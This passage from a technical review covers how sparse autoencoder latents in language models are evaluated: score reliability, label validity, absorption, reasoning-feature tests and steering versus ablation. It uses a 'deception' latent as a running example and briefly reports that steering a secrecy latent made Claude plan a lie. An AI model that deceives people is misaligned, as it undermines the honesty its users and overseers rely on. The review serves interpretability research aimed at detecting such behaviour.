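Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents per SAE, mainly by fuzzing, in which a judge sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marks fit the latent's description. In the larger models, the random versions scored about as well as the trained one, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models, and the paper mentions earlier work in which such scores could be used to distinguish trained from random single-layer transformers.

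A random network can produce describable latents because it does not scramble its input. If x = Dz, where z is a sparse code, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

Heap and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Random layers may change the directions but keep the same sparse code, or they may make their input sparser. Their small experiments gave some support to both. Either way, a given token still produces similar vectors wherever it occurs, and an SAE can find them. For example, one latent from an untrained model fired on the word "papers", and its description mentioned that word.

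That description accurately states what the latent detects, so the score was correct in this case. But the description cannot be evidence that the model learned a concept, because this model had not learned anything. The models differed in the kinds of latents they had, which the average score did not show. Latents from random models mostly fired on one or a few distinct tokens. In the trained models, latents in later layers fired on a wider range of tokens, and only the trained model had latents that both fired on many different tokens and were well described.

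Heap and colleagues therefore do not claim that SAEs miss what training adds. Their paper first circulated as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the new title shifts the criticism from the SAEs to the metrics. Gerasimov and colleagues' later test of a randomised GPT-2 supports the change, since stability across seeds did distinguish it from the trained model.

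### Scores for individual latents

A benchmark reports the average over hundreds of latents, but a researcher who labels one latent wants to know that latent's score. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how repeatable individual latents' scores are. They took about 250 latents from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and varied four choices in the scoring procedure: the text corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the model that writes the description, and the wording of the description. For each choice, they computed an intraclass correlation, which measures how reliable the individual scores are.

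Detection, the method closest to SAEBench's, had a reliability of 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus when only the draw of examples changed. The ten latents with the best detection scores on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. On Pythia, a reliability of 0.18 limits detection's correlation with the true accuracy of the label to √0.18, or 0.42. Simulation, in which a judge predicts the activation on every token, had a reliability of about zero. Rewording the description affected detection little, with reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.93. Fuzzing, the method Heap and colleagues mainly used, never exceeded 0.35 under any of the changes.

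More draws would help in some cases. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of n equivalent measurements, each with reliability ρ, has a reliability of

nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Detection on Pythia would therefore need 14 draws to reach a reliability of 0.75, the usual threshold for "good", and no number of draws would be enough for simulation.

These results are compatible with the 0.5% variation in Chanin's retest, because errors in individual scores largely cancel in an average. When Chanin kept the same 1,000 latents in every run, the average score had a standard deviation of 0.002. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation for a single latent's score is about 0.002 × √1,000, or 0.06, which is close to the 1/14 that one passage contributes to the score.

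Scores also depended more on the scoring procedure than on the SAE's design. For simulation on Pythia, the draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%. In every case, the four choices together accounted for more variance than the design. Comparing four sources of variance with one is a little unfair, and a latent that scores differently on Wikipedia and on computer code may simply be specialised. But scores also failed to repeat between two general collections of web text, where specialisation is an unlikely explanation. Differences between designs were small and inconsistent. Matryoshka and standard SAEs on Pythia differed by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation and by 0.01 on fuzzing. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with new draws before attributing a difference to an SAE's design, and they note that passing this check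 would establish reliability but not validity.

### Ranking dictionaries and certifying features

For ranking whole dictionaries, sae-probes has the best support among the task scores. Its results are repeatable and can separate fairly similar SAEs, and the simpler form of probing tracked true directions on artificial data. Strictly speaking, it ranks encoders by how well a few latents detect concepts that people have labelled. RAVEL's disentanglement score is a useful complement because it depends on the decoder and on the model's behaviour, but its relation to true features is unknown, and a Soft-Frozen Decoder does as well on it as a trained SAE. Squared error ranks dictionaries by how accurately they reconstruct activations. Average automated interpretability scores roughly measure how well descriptions fit latents, and only large differences in them are informative. At present, SCR and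 TPP are not a sound basis for any decision.

A dictionary's good benchmark rank is weak evidence that its latent labelled "deception" tracks deception, because a dictionary with no such latent can still have a high average over 113 datasets. Probing for deception would be a more direct test, but the procedure uses the dataset's own labels to choose from tens of thousands of latents. It picks the latent that best separates the two sets of passages. That latent may again track whispering instead of deception, and held-out passages from the same source would not expose the mistake.

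Automated interpretability is the only one of these scores that starts from the latent and its description, and it is the least repeatable for single latents. Its test is also a weak check on whether the description names the right concept, because most of the passages are random and cover unrelated topics such as cookery or football. A judge given the description "deception" will correctly reject them whether the latent tracks deception, secrecy or whispering.

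## Whether a feature's label fits when it fires

The passages where a latent's activation is highest suggest a label for it but cannot confirm that label. They also exclude passages that fit the label but did not activate the latent.

### Circular labelling

A labeller might read the 20 passages that activate a latent most strongly, find a liar in each, and write "deception". The label fits all 20 passages, but she wrote it to fit them, and "film dialogue" might have fitted them just as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues more generally that people can tell many plausible stories about any behaviour once they have seen it, so explanations in words are especially prone to false positives.

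In a held-out test, someone predicts from the label alone where the latent will fire in passages the labeller never saw. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes two automatic labels that failed in this way, both far too general. One was about web-development instructions, but texts written to fit it did not activate the latent, apparently because the latent responds to a single programming language, Dart. The other was "third-person singular verbs", but the latent responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

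In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), people reviewed 100 cases in which a model's description of a latent had scored zero for agreement with the automatic label. They attributed 43.5% of these zero scores to a poor automatic label. They reviewed only disagreements, so the overall share of poor labels is presumably lower.

A held-out test is still too easy if its passages all come from the latent's strongest activations. In an intruder test, the judge picks out the passage that does not belong with the others. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) reports accuracy up to 20% higher for passages from the top tenth of a latent's activations than for passages from the bottom tenth. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which had crowd workers check descriptions of neurons in vision models, found that descriptions based only on the strongest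 activations were too specific to fit the weaker ones, the opposite of the error in the Dart example.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a procedure that avoids most of these problems. The describer and the tester work from separate sets of articles. The test passages include up to 50 that activate the latent, drawn from all four quarters of its activation range, and 50 random ones that don't. A harder version replaces the random passages with ones that activate a different latent with a similar decoder direction. For a deception latent, these might well be about secrecy.

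Two language models write the descriptions, and each tests the other's. This removes the method variance from a model grading its own work, but two models trained on similar text may still share mistakes. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) call the usual arrangement a self-referential loop because language models both write and grade the labels. They use agreement among several describers and several scores to help people decide which latents to inspect, and acknowledge that the describers may agree because of a shared bias.

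### Precision and sensitivity

Two proportions describe how well a label fits. Precision is the probability that the concept is present when the latent fires. Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the probability that the latent fires when the concept is present. Here are invented counts for a deception latent on 100,000 passages:

| | Deception present | No deception | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
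| Latent fires | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Latent silent | 810 | 98,990 | 99,800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The latent fires on 200 passages, 190 of which contain deception, so its precision is 190/200 = 0.95. There are 1,000 deceptive passages in total, so its sensitivity is 190/1,000 = 0.19. A labeller who reads only the 20 passages with the strongest activations will probably find deception in all of them, but she won't see the 810 deceptive passages on which the latent didn't fire.

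Adding random passages to the test barely helps it detect misses. If an automated test mixes four activating passages with ten random ones, and the judge recognises deception perfectly, the judge will make an average of 0.2 errors on the activating passages and 0.08 on the random ones, for an accuracy of 0.98. If the latent had the same precision but fired on all 1,000 deceptions, the accuracy would be about 0.985. The 810 misses lower the accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

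Precision also depends on how common the concept is. If deception were ten times rarer but the latent's sensitivity and false-alarm rate stayed the same, the latent would fire correctly on 19 passages and wrongly on about 10, so its precision would fall to 0.65. Precision measured on film scripts may therefore be much higher than precision on a model's ordinary output. Raising the activation threshold for firing usually improves precision, but it can only lower sensitivity.

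For some concepts, no single latent can fire on every example and nothing else. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of examples and prove that a ReLU latent can match it exactly only if a flat boundary in activation space separates those examples from everything else. This is because the latent fires on everything to one side of such a boundary. Suppose a model stored temperature along one direction. A latent could pick out "hot" by firing above some point, but not "lukewarm", which has colder things on one side and hotter things on the other. To pick out "lukewarm", a reader would need two latents, one that fires above a lower limit and one that fires below an upper limit, and would count only the cases where both fire.

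### Measuring sensitivity with new texts

Sensitivity is harder to measure than precision because the researcher has to find examples of the concept without using the latent. In the invented data, a random sample of 1,000 passages would contain only about ten examples of deception. Tian, Tian and Hu (*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, 2025) had a language model write the test texts instead. For each latent, they gave the model 15 short passages that activate it, asked for ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many of these activated the latent. They did not show the model a label, so a bad label could not lower the score.

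The sample was 10,000 latents from an SAE with about a million, trained on Gemma-2-2B. Of these, 2,061 were kept because they fired often enough to supply 15 passages and still fired on at least 90% of the passages after shortening. Most had high sensitivity. However, of the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. With ten texts per latent, a latent with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time, so chance may account for some of the 82, but such a latent would almost never score 0.2 or less.

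To check whether the generated texts were poor imitations, human judges compared the original passages with 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their latents, without knowing which texts were generated. They rated 79% of these texts indistinguishable in kind from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the latent. The low scores therefore seem to reflect the latents rather than poor imitation.

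Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. These averages are probably too high, since the filter removed rare latents and those that need a long context. They also measure sensitivity only to the kind of passage that already activates the latent. If a "deception" latent's 15 passages were all about forged invoices, the new texts would be too, and the latent could score 1.0 even if it never fired on a polite lie. When Tian and colleagues tried adding automatic labels to the prompt, the new texts activated the latents less often, which they attribute to labels that are too general. To defend a label, a researcher therefore needs texts written from the label as well as from the examples.

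Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of it. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2, had GPT-4o write the paraphrases, and checked by hand that these kept the meaning. They crossed three dictionary widths with three values of k, the number of latents that TopK may keep. The table gives the average sensitivity of rare latents:

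| Setting | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 32, 64, 128 | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width = 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

At the largest width, raising k from 32 to 128 reduced the reconstruction error from 1.35 to 0.89 but made sensitivity worse. The researchers attribute the loss of sensitivity to TopK's cutoff, because a latent just above it can drop out when other latents overtake it, even if its own score has hardly changed. Of the activations nearest the cutoff, 94% disappeared on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

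A training penalty for such reversals raised sensitivity from 0.467 to 0.555 on texts not used for tuning, with almost no loss of fidelity. The gain was much smaller on a Qwen model, and sensitivity fell slightly on Gemma-2-9B.

The effect of k may be smaller than it looks, because a larger k admits weaker activations. The test counts these as active on the original text, so the average can fall even if the strong activations are as stable as before. The researchers also averaged the model's activations over each text before encoding them, although they had trained the SAEs on single tokens. This may be why Tian and colleagues, who tested single tokens in SAEs of a different design, found that sensitivity rose slightly with L0. "Rare" here means active on 0.5% to 5% of the activation vectors. The averages leave out about three quarters of the live latents in the main SAE, which fire less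 often than that.

### Splitting and absorption in language models

Low sensitivity is sometimes due to absorption, in which a latent for a specific concept fires in place of the latent for a more general one. The parent–child example showed how this follows from the sparsity penalty. To measure absorption in language models, Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word, a concept whose presence is indisputable. They trained a probe for each letter on Gemma-2-2B's activations and took the latent whose encoder direction was closest to each probe. No SAE's latents did as well as the probes. In SAEs with a low L0, the letter latents tended to have high precision and low sensitivity, and in those with a high L0 the reverse was true.

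One latent seemed to represent "starts with S" and had an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on the word "short". A latent for "short" fired instead. Its decoder direction was only about a fifth as closely aligned with the S probe as the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the S direction as the main latent does when it fires. Ablating it damaged the model's spelling of "short" far more than ablating any other latent did. When the researchers first removed the S component from its direction, the ablation no longer had a significant effect. The "short" latent therefore carried the information that the word starts with S, which its label does not mention.

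Splitting is less harmful. In another SAE, one latent fired on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another on those starting with a capital "L". Chanin and colleagues detect splitting by training a probe on the best k latents and then adding one more. If F1 rises by more than 0.03, they count the extra latent as part of a split.

They count an absorption when none of the split latents fires on a word, the probe still identifies its first letter correctly, and one other latent, aligned with the probe, has a much larger ablation effect than the rest. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe gets right. The rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. It is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent still fires weakly. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for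 Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also counts partial absorption and extends the test from first letters to families of concepts.

After a split, a researcher can repair the label by narrowing it ("starts with a capital L") or by applying the broad label to both latents together. Absorption is harder to repair because an accurate label, such as "starts with S, except in 'short'", has to grow with every exception, and the exceptions depend on the other latents in the dictionary rather than on the concept. The deception latent that missed forged invoices in the parent–child example would need the same kind of list. *Beyond a Bag of Features* found that adding an adjective to a noun can switch off many of the latents that were active on the noun alone, which gives some reason to expect such gaps outside spelling.

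Kim and colleagues have people compare pairs of similar latents and judge whether the boundary between them corresponds to a real distinction. Scoring latents one at a time will not reveal an arbitrary boundary, because each latent can look coherent on its own.

### Candidate features for reasoning

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested labels for reasoning, which is much closer to what safety researchers care about than a simple concept like a word's first letter. Several earlier studies had found "reasoning features" by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with activations on other text. Ma and colleagues used the same method and then tried to refute the results.

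The researchers sampled 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 ordinary web texts and recorded each latent's highest activation on each text. They ranked latents by Cohen's d, the difference between a latent's average on the reasoning texts and its average on the web texts, divided by the pooled standard deviation, and kept the top 100. They did this for 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. In the main experiments, the average d of the top 100 ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, conventionally considered medium to large.

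The researchers first tested for false alarms. For each candidate, they found the words that activated it most and inserted a few of them into web text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the combination, this raised the activations of 45% to 90% of the candidates by at least 0.2 standard deviations. That range is somewhat generous, because 0.2 is a small effect and they counted the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. At their threshold for a large effect, 0.8, the range in the main experiments was 23% to 66%.

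The second test covered the candidates that had not responded to inserted words, up to 20 per combination. For each latent, the language model Gemini 3 Pro guessed what it was detecting and then wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was text that contained no reasoning but should activate the latent, and it succeeded if activation reached half the latent's maximum on the reasoning texts. The second was a paraphrase of a reasoning text that should not activate the latent, and it succeeded if activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each. None of the 248 latents passed. Many responded to opening phrases such as "Let's break down" or to the formal phrasing of textbook problems.

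The standard is strict, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. Three false alarms and three misses, found by a capable model searching for them, show that a latent has exceptions, but they don't measure its precision or sensitivity on ordinary text, so even a good deception latent might fail. The result of 0 out of 248 would be stronger evidence against these labels if latents with well-established labels usually passed the same search.

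The results from inserting words are harder to reconcile with the label "reasoning." A latent that detects talk of deception could reasonably fire when somebody inserts "lied" into a recipe, because the word refers to deception. But inserting "wait" or "therefore" into a text doesn't add reasoning to it. A latent that fires on these words regardless of context may be a good detector of the style in which people and models write out their reasoning, but "reasoning" is the wrong label for it.

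Ma and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why an SAE might favour such cues. Suppose reasoning text adds two parts to an activation vector. One is a cue of strength 1 along a single direction, for a word such as "wait". The other is the varied content of the reasoning, also of typical length 1 but spread over 100 other directions, with a typical size of 0.1 in each. Even with a perfect dictionary, a sparsity penalty of λ = 0.4 reduces every activation by 0.2 and sets any activation below 0.2 to zero. The cue keeps an activation of 0.8, or 64% of its squared length. By their theorem, the varied part keeps at most about 5% of its squared length. They present this as motivation, not as a model of how SAEs train. The argument also doesn't rule out that many latents together track reasoning when no single one does.

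### The best of thousands

Choosing candidates from a large dictionary creates another problem, which would arise even if no latent had anything to do with the concept. Suppose that m unrelated latents are independent of one another and that a researcher correlates each with a label on n texts. The correlations vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The probability that a normal variable exceeds its mean by t standard deviations falls roughly as e^(−t²/2), so we expect about one of the m latents to get that far when m·e^(−t²/2) = 1, which gives t = √(2 ln m). The highest correlation is therefore roughly

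√(2 ln m / n)

For 16,384 latents, this is about 0.14 with 1,000 texts and 0.44 with 100 texts. The second value is about as high as the 0.42 correlation between the deception latent and people's ratings in the invented example of attenuation.

The problem is worse for rare concepts, because the normal approximation fails. Suppose that only ten of 1,000 texts contain deception and that a latent fires on just one text. If that text is one of the ten, the correlation is 0.31. A large dictionary may have many unrelated latents that fire on a single text, and about one in a hundred of them will reach this correlation by chance.

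The reasoning candidates' effect is too large to be explained by chance. With equal-sized groups, a d of 0.68 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32, while the formula gives only about 0.10 for 2,000 texts. The latents do distinguish the two sets of texts, but they do so by the texts' wording. Testing them on new texts from the same source would not reveal this confound, though it would reveal a chance association.

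Both kinds of error can arise when researchers start from a dataset and look for the latent that predicts it best. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examined such latents for many datasets. Some had descriptions that fitted the task. For example, the latent chosen to tell whether a historical figure was male fires on references to women. Others had incorrect automatic labels, and some seemed unrelated to the meaning of their dataset.

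### Controlling false discoveries

A researcher listing latents related to a concept can try to limit the proportion of false entries. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, did this with a statistical method that uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of variables. Each knockoff has the same pattern of correlations with the other variables as its original, but it carries no information about the label beyond what the originals carry.

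Enkhbayar took the 512 most active latents of an SAE on Pythia-70M, made a knockoff of each, and trained one classifier on all 1,024 variables to predict whether a film review was positive. Each latent's score is the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its knockoff's weight:

W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its knockoff|

An irrelevant latent is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of latents with W at or below −t is therefore an estimate of how many irrelevant ones have W at or above t. The method picks the smallest t for which

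(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

where q is the false discovery rate that the researcher will accept. With q = 0.1 and 4,096 sentences, Enkhbayar selected 129 latents.

The method guarantees that the share of false discoveries is at most 10% on average over many repetitions, but the share in any one list of 129 latents may be higher. Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the latents are noise or spurious, which does not follow. The method limits false discoveries but not misses, and a latent that duplicates information in its neighbours can easily score below its knockoff and be missed.

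The guarantee also requires knockoffs drawn from the right distribution. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian, whereas SAE activations are never negative and are mostly zero. The procedure needs more texts than latents, so Enkhbayar first discarded over 98% of the dictionary, including all the least active latents. A latent for a rare concept, such as a model's own deception, would probably have been discarded.

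Enkhbayar notes that even a true discovery is only an association with the dataset's labels, not a causal effect. The concept's name can also fit the discovered latent poorly. For example, the latent with the highest W fires on 74% of the sentences. If half the sentences are positive, its precision as a detector of positive reviews cannot exceed 0.5/0.74, or about 0.67.

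## What steering and ablation add

A correlation between a latent and a dataset's labels shows that they occur together, but not how the latent affects the model's output. To measure that effect, researchers change the latent's activation and observe the output. Of the three claims that a label such as "deception" can imply (detection, representation, and use), this tests use, and a positive result also supports representation. It provides little evidence about detection, because changing an activation by hand does not show which passages would have produced it.

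### What a change in output shows

Most interventions on a latent leave the rest of the activation vector alone. The researcher encodes x, changes one latent's activation from z to a chosen value z′, decodes the result and adds the SAE's error term back. The vector then moves only along that latent's decoder direction d:

x′ = x + (z′ − z)d

Steering usually sets z′ high, while ablation sets it to zero or to an average, so they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same latent. Suppose a model's output stays the same until z exceeds 10 and then rises by z − 10, and z never exceeds 5 on ordinary text. Steering z to 25 raises the output by 15, but ablating the latent changes nothing on ordinary text. Steering shows that the direction can affect the output, but not that the model normally uses it. For example, steering the secrecy latent made Claude plan a lie, which is evidence only that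 the latent can have this effect. To test whether Claude normally uses it, someone would have to ablate it while Claude was telling an ordinary untruth.

A successful ablation shows only that the model uses something the latent contributes, which may not be what the label describes. The "short" latent, for instance, mattered to Gemma's spelling because it carried information about the word's first letter, which is not part of its label. The kind of change matters as well as its size. Ablating a deception latent should make false answers true, and if it only makes them less fluent, the result does not support the label.

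### Why association does not determine the effect

Intervening on latents takes more work than computing correlations, so researchers commonly choose latents by correlation and assume that the most strongly correlated ones will have the largest effects. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that this assumption does not hold in general.

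Their construction uses two models that give the same output on every available prompt. Suppose that activations have two coordinates, x₁ for deception and x₂ for whispering, and that the two are equal in every available prompt. Let one model's output be F = x₁ and the other's be G = x₂. Every correlation, significance test and probe then gives the same result for both. Raising the deception coordinate by 1 while holding whispering fixed raises F by 1 and leaves G unchanged. A third model, with output 2x₂ − x₁, also agrees with the other two on every available prompt, but the same change lowers its output by 1. The observations therefore determine neither the size of the effect nor its sign.

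In general, the alternative model is

G(x) = F(x) + ζ·(x − x₀)

where x₀ is any observed activation vector and ζ is a direction at right angles to every difference between observed vectors. The added term is zero on all the observed data, but it changes the effect of any push that has a component along ζ.

How much this matters depends on how varied the prompts are. Guo and colleagues grouped prompts by task, answer and length, with at most eleven per group in the evaluation data. Eleven vectors can differ along at most ten dimensions, so it is unsurprising that nearly all of a typical steering push lay outside the observed span. A large, varied corpus could cover every dimension, in which case this construction would no longer work. The correlation could still be misleading, and Guo and colleagues derive an exact formula for its error.

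They start from a linear probe that predicts the output from the activation's position along a latent's decoder direction at the last token. The probe's slope times the average size of the intervention gives a predicted change. They compare this with the attribution, which is the effect to a first approximation. To compute it, they take the gradient (the rate at which the output changes as each entry of the activation vector changes), multiply it by the intervention and average over prompts. The difference between the prediction and the attribution has three parts:

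- The Stein residual is the error from fitting a straight line to a curved response. If the output is 0 on prompts where the latent's score is 0, and 1 where it is 10, the line has a slope of 0.1. But if the output jumps from 0 to 1 halfway between, a small push from either end does nothing.
- The omitted-variable term arises when the probe relies on something that the intervention does not move. Whispering is an example. Another is a latent that fires only on earlier tokens, which a probe on the last token cannot register.
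- The edit–gradient covariance arises when the intervention is largest on the prompts where the model is most sensitive. Suppose a latent fires with strength 10 on one prompt in ten, and that each unit adds 0.5 to the output there and nothing elsewhere. Ablation lowers the output by 0.5 on average. Multiplying the average change in activation, −1, by the average sensitivity, 0.05, gives a drop of only 0.05.

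### Testing the predictions on real models

Guo and colleagues tested both kinds of prediction on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with one public SAE. Their eleven tasks included recalling capitals, giving antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers. The median attribution was only 3% to 5% of the probe's slope among latents selected by a statistical importance score.

For ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe in 17% to 35%. The probe's figures are worse than guessing partly because a prediction of zero counts as a miss. On GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, the probe predicted little or no change for about a third of the selected latents, although their attributions were not negligible. Almost none of these latents fired on the last token. On Llama, the probe made such predictions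 for only 4% of the latents, yet it still matched only 35% of the signs. The Llama sample had only 23 latent-task pairs.

In one example, the importance score's ranking was misleading. Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent ranked first by the importance score barely changed this probability. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the second ablation moved the activation vector only a quarter as far. The gradient closely predicted both results. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their aggregate results, so it does not show how common the problem is. They also compared, again after seeing those results, how often each method ranked first the candidate with the largest response to steering at its maximum observed activation. Over the four models, attribution did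 so in 16 of 28 cases, the importance score in three and the probe's slope in one.

A gradient is by definition the effect of a very small push, so its close agreement with the effects of such pushes is nearly guaranteed, but the effect of steering at five times a latent's maximum activation differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half for most latents. Still, computing the gradient takes only one backward pass through the model per prompt, so a researcher with access to the weights has little reason to infer an effect from a correlation.

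### Directions that detect and directions that steer

The direction that best detects a concept can differ from the direction that best changes it, even when both come from the same labelled data. Suppose a concept raises two coordinates of the activation vector by 1 each. Among texts that all have the concept, or all lack it, the first coordinate has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 9. The best linear detector weights each coordinate by its shift divided by its variance, which gives (1, 1/9), so it gives little weight to the noisier coordinate. But the concept raises both coordinates equally, so to imitate its effect on the activations we would push along (1, 1).

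Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a continuous range of directions between these two:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the average activation vectors with and without the concept, and Σ is the covariance within each group. A small λ gives a direction close to the best detector, and a large λ gives one close to the mean difference. They tested these directions on truthfulness and sentiment in three models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. A direction could seem to steer better just because it disturbs the model more, so they compared all the directions at the same level of side effects, measured as the KL divergence between the model's predictions on neutral sentences with and without steering.

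The best detectors ranked a random example with the concept above one without it 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the mean difference. Steering worked better with directions closer to the mean difference in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For truthfulness, steering with the best detector had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two did 27% to 56% better. That advantage shrank or disappeared when detection and steering used matching texts, so exactly which direction steers best is uncertain.

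These directions came from labelled data rather than an SAE. An SAE latent already has separate directions for detection and steering, its encoder row and its decoder direction, so the result isn't evidence that steering with latents fails. But it does explain why good detection is such weak evidence of good steering, as the results with shuffled decoders in Chanin's audit also suggested.

### Steering with labelled latents

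The best-known test of steering with SAEs is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares it with other methods. A language model judge gives the steered text separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. SAEs steered poorly. Linear probes were among the worst methods at steering, even though they were among the best at detecting concepts.

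Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that researchers had been steering with the wrong latents. They distinguish input features, which reflect the tokens that activate them, from output features, which promote a recognisable set of tokens. They find this set by projecting a latent's decoder direction onto the vocabulary and taking the top 20 tokens. The input score is the share of the latent's top activating tokens that belong to the set. The output score measures how much, after the neutral prompt "In my experience,", amplifying the latent raises the rank and probability of the set's leading token.

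Few latents in Gemma 2 had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were concentrated in the early layers and high output scores in the late ones. For example, a latent in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 for "primary" and an output score near zero. A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for "hair", and moderate steering with it produced a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

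Removing latents with low output scores improved the benchmark results on Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Mean difference | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

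The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe compares their filtered latents with the scores Wu and colleagues reported. Compared with their own unfiltered rerun, the gain is 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filter also discards concepts along with latents, which is a problem if the goal is to steer a particular concept, such as deception, rather than to find any latent that steers well. *From Input to Output* (2026) therefore measures steering scores against the share of concepts retained. On Gemma-2-2B, an automated agent that used both what activates a latent and how the latent affects the output did 23.2% better than no filter and 30.5% better than the output-score filter. By those figures, the output-score filter did slightly worse than no filter.

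A poor steering score may also result from a poor label. The concepts in AxBench are automatic labels for latents. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced these with tags that Stack Exchange users gave their own posts. They matched a latent to a tag such as "baseball" if its firing distinguished posts with that tag from other posts, and kept the 50 best matches among latents that passed an output-score filter. On several forums, steering scored about as well as the LoRA result that Wu and colleagues reported, but below prompting.

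Some of this gain comes from easier concepts, since prompting improved too. But steering came close to prompting on the concept-inclusion rating, which it had not done with the automatic labels. Dropping the output-score filter made only a modest difference. So for common topics, a label that accurately describes when a latent fires can also describe its effect on the output. Such topics may be the easiest case, because a model that writes more about baseball will also use more baseball words.

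The connection is weaker across whole dictionaries. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained 90 SAEs of five designs on three models and compared their average automated interpretability scores with their average steering scores. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.298, so the two scores ranked a pair of SAEs in the same order about 65% of the time. Keeping only latents that strongly changed the model's confidence in its next token improved steering, but the correlation fell to 0.08 (95% interval −0.06 to 0.22).

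This is good evidence against using interpretability scores to choose a dictionary for steering. It is weaker evidence about labels, because noise in the scores would lower the correlation, and an average over a dictionary cannot show whether its well-labelled latents are the ones that steer well.

### Unnaturally large pushes

Steering often pushes a latent far beyond any activation that text produces. The model's output may then reflect damage, or a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use. When the "hair" latent was set too high, Gemma just repeated the word "hair".

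A dose curve helps to separate these cases. The researcher measures the effect at several strengths, from ablation through the latent's natural range and beyond. An effect that grows steadily within that range is evidence about how the model ordinarily works, whereas one that appears only at five times the latent's natural maximum is evidence about what the model can be made to do. The strengths can't be the same for all latents, because some need a stronger push than others to produce the same effect. Khan, Channawar and colleagues found in *Look Before You Steer* (2026) that the strength needed for a fixed effect depends partly on how closely other decoder directions cluster around the latent's own. Jørgensen and Hansen chose the strength for each latent separately.

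Ablation at natural strength avoids large pushes because it removes only what the latent was contributing. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ablated latents of Gemma-2-2B this way in many contexts. They ran the later layers on the SAE's reconstruction with and without the latent and recorded the change in the logits, the scores from which the model computes its token probabilities. Because both runs used the reconstruction, reconstruction error could not account for the change. Few latents changed the logits in the same direction every time. Latents for facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects confined to a few directions, while the effects of latents involved in copying a word or applying a rule from the prompt were mostly scattered.

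A latent can have a stable role even if the tokens it promotes vary between prompts. One that helps the model copy a word should promote "enlarged" in one prompt and "chair" in another. Deception may well be similar, because the false answer is "yes" to some questions and "no" to others. A latent that made a model deceive would then have no fixed set of favoured tokens, and a filter based on such a set might discard it. Researchers would have to score the answers as true or false to see the latent's consistent effect.

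### Side effects

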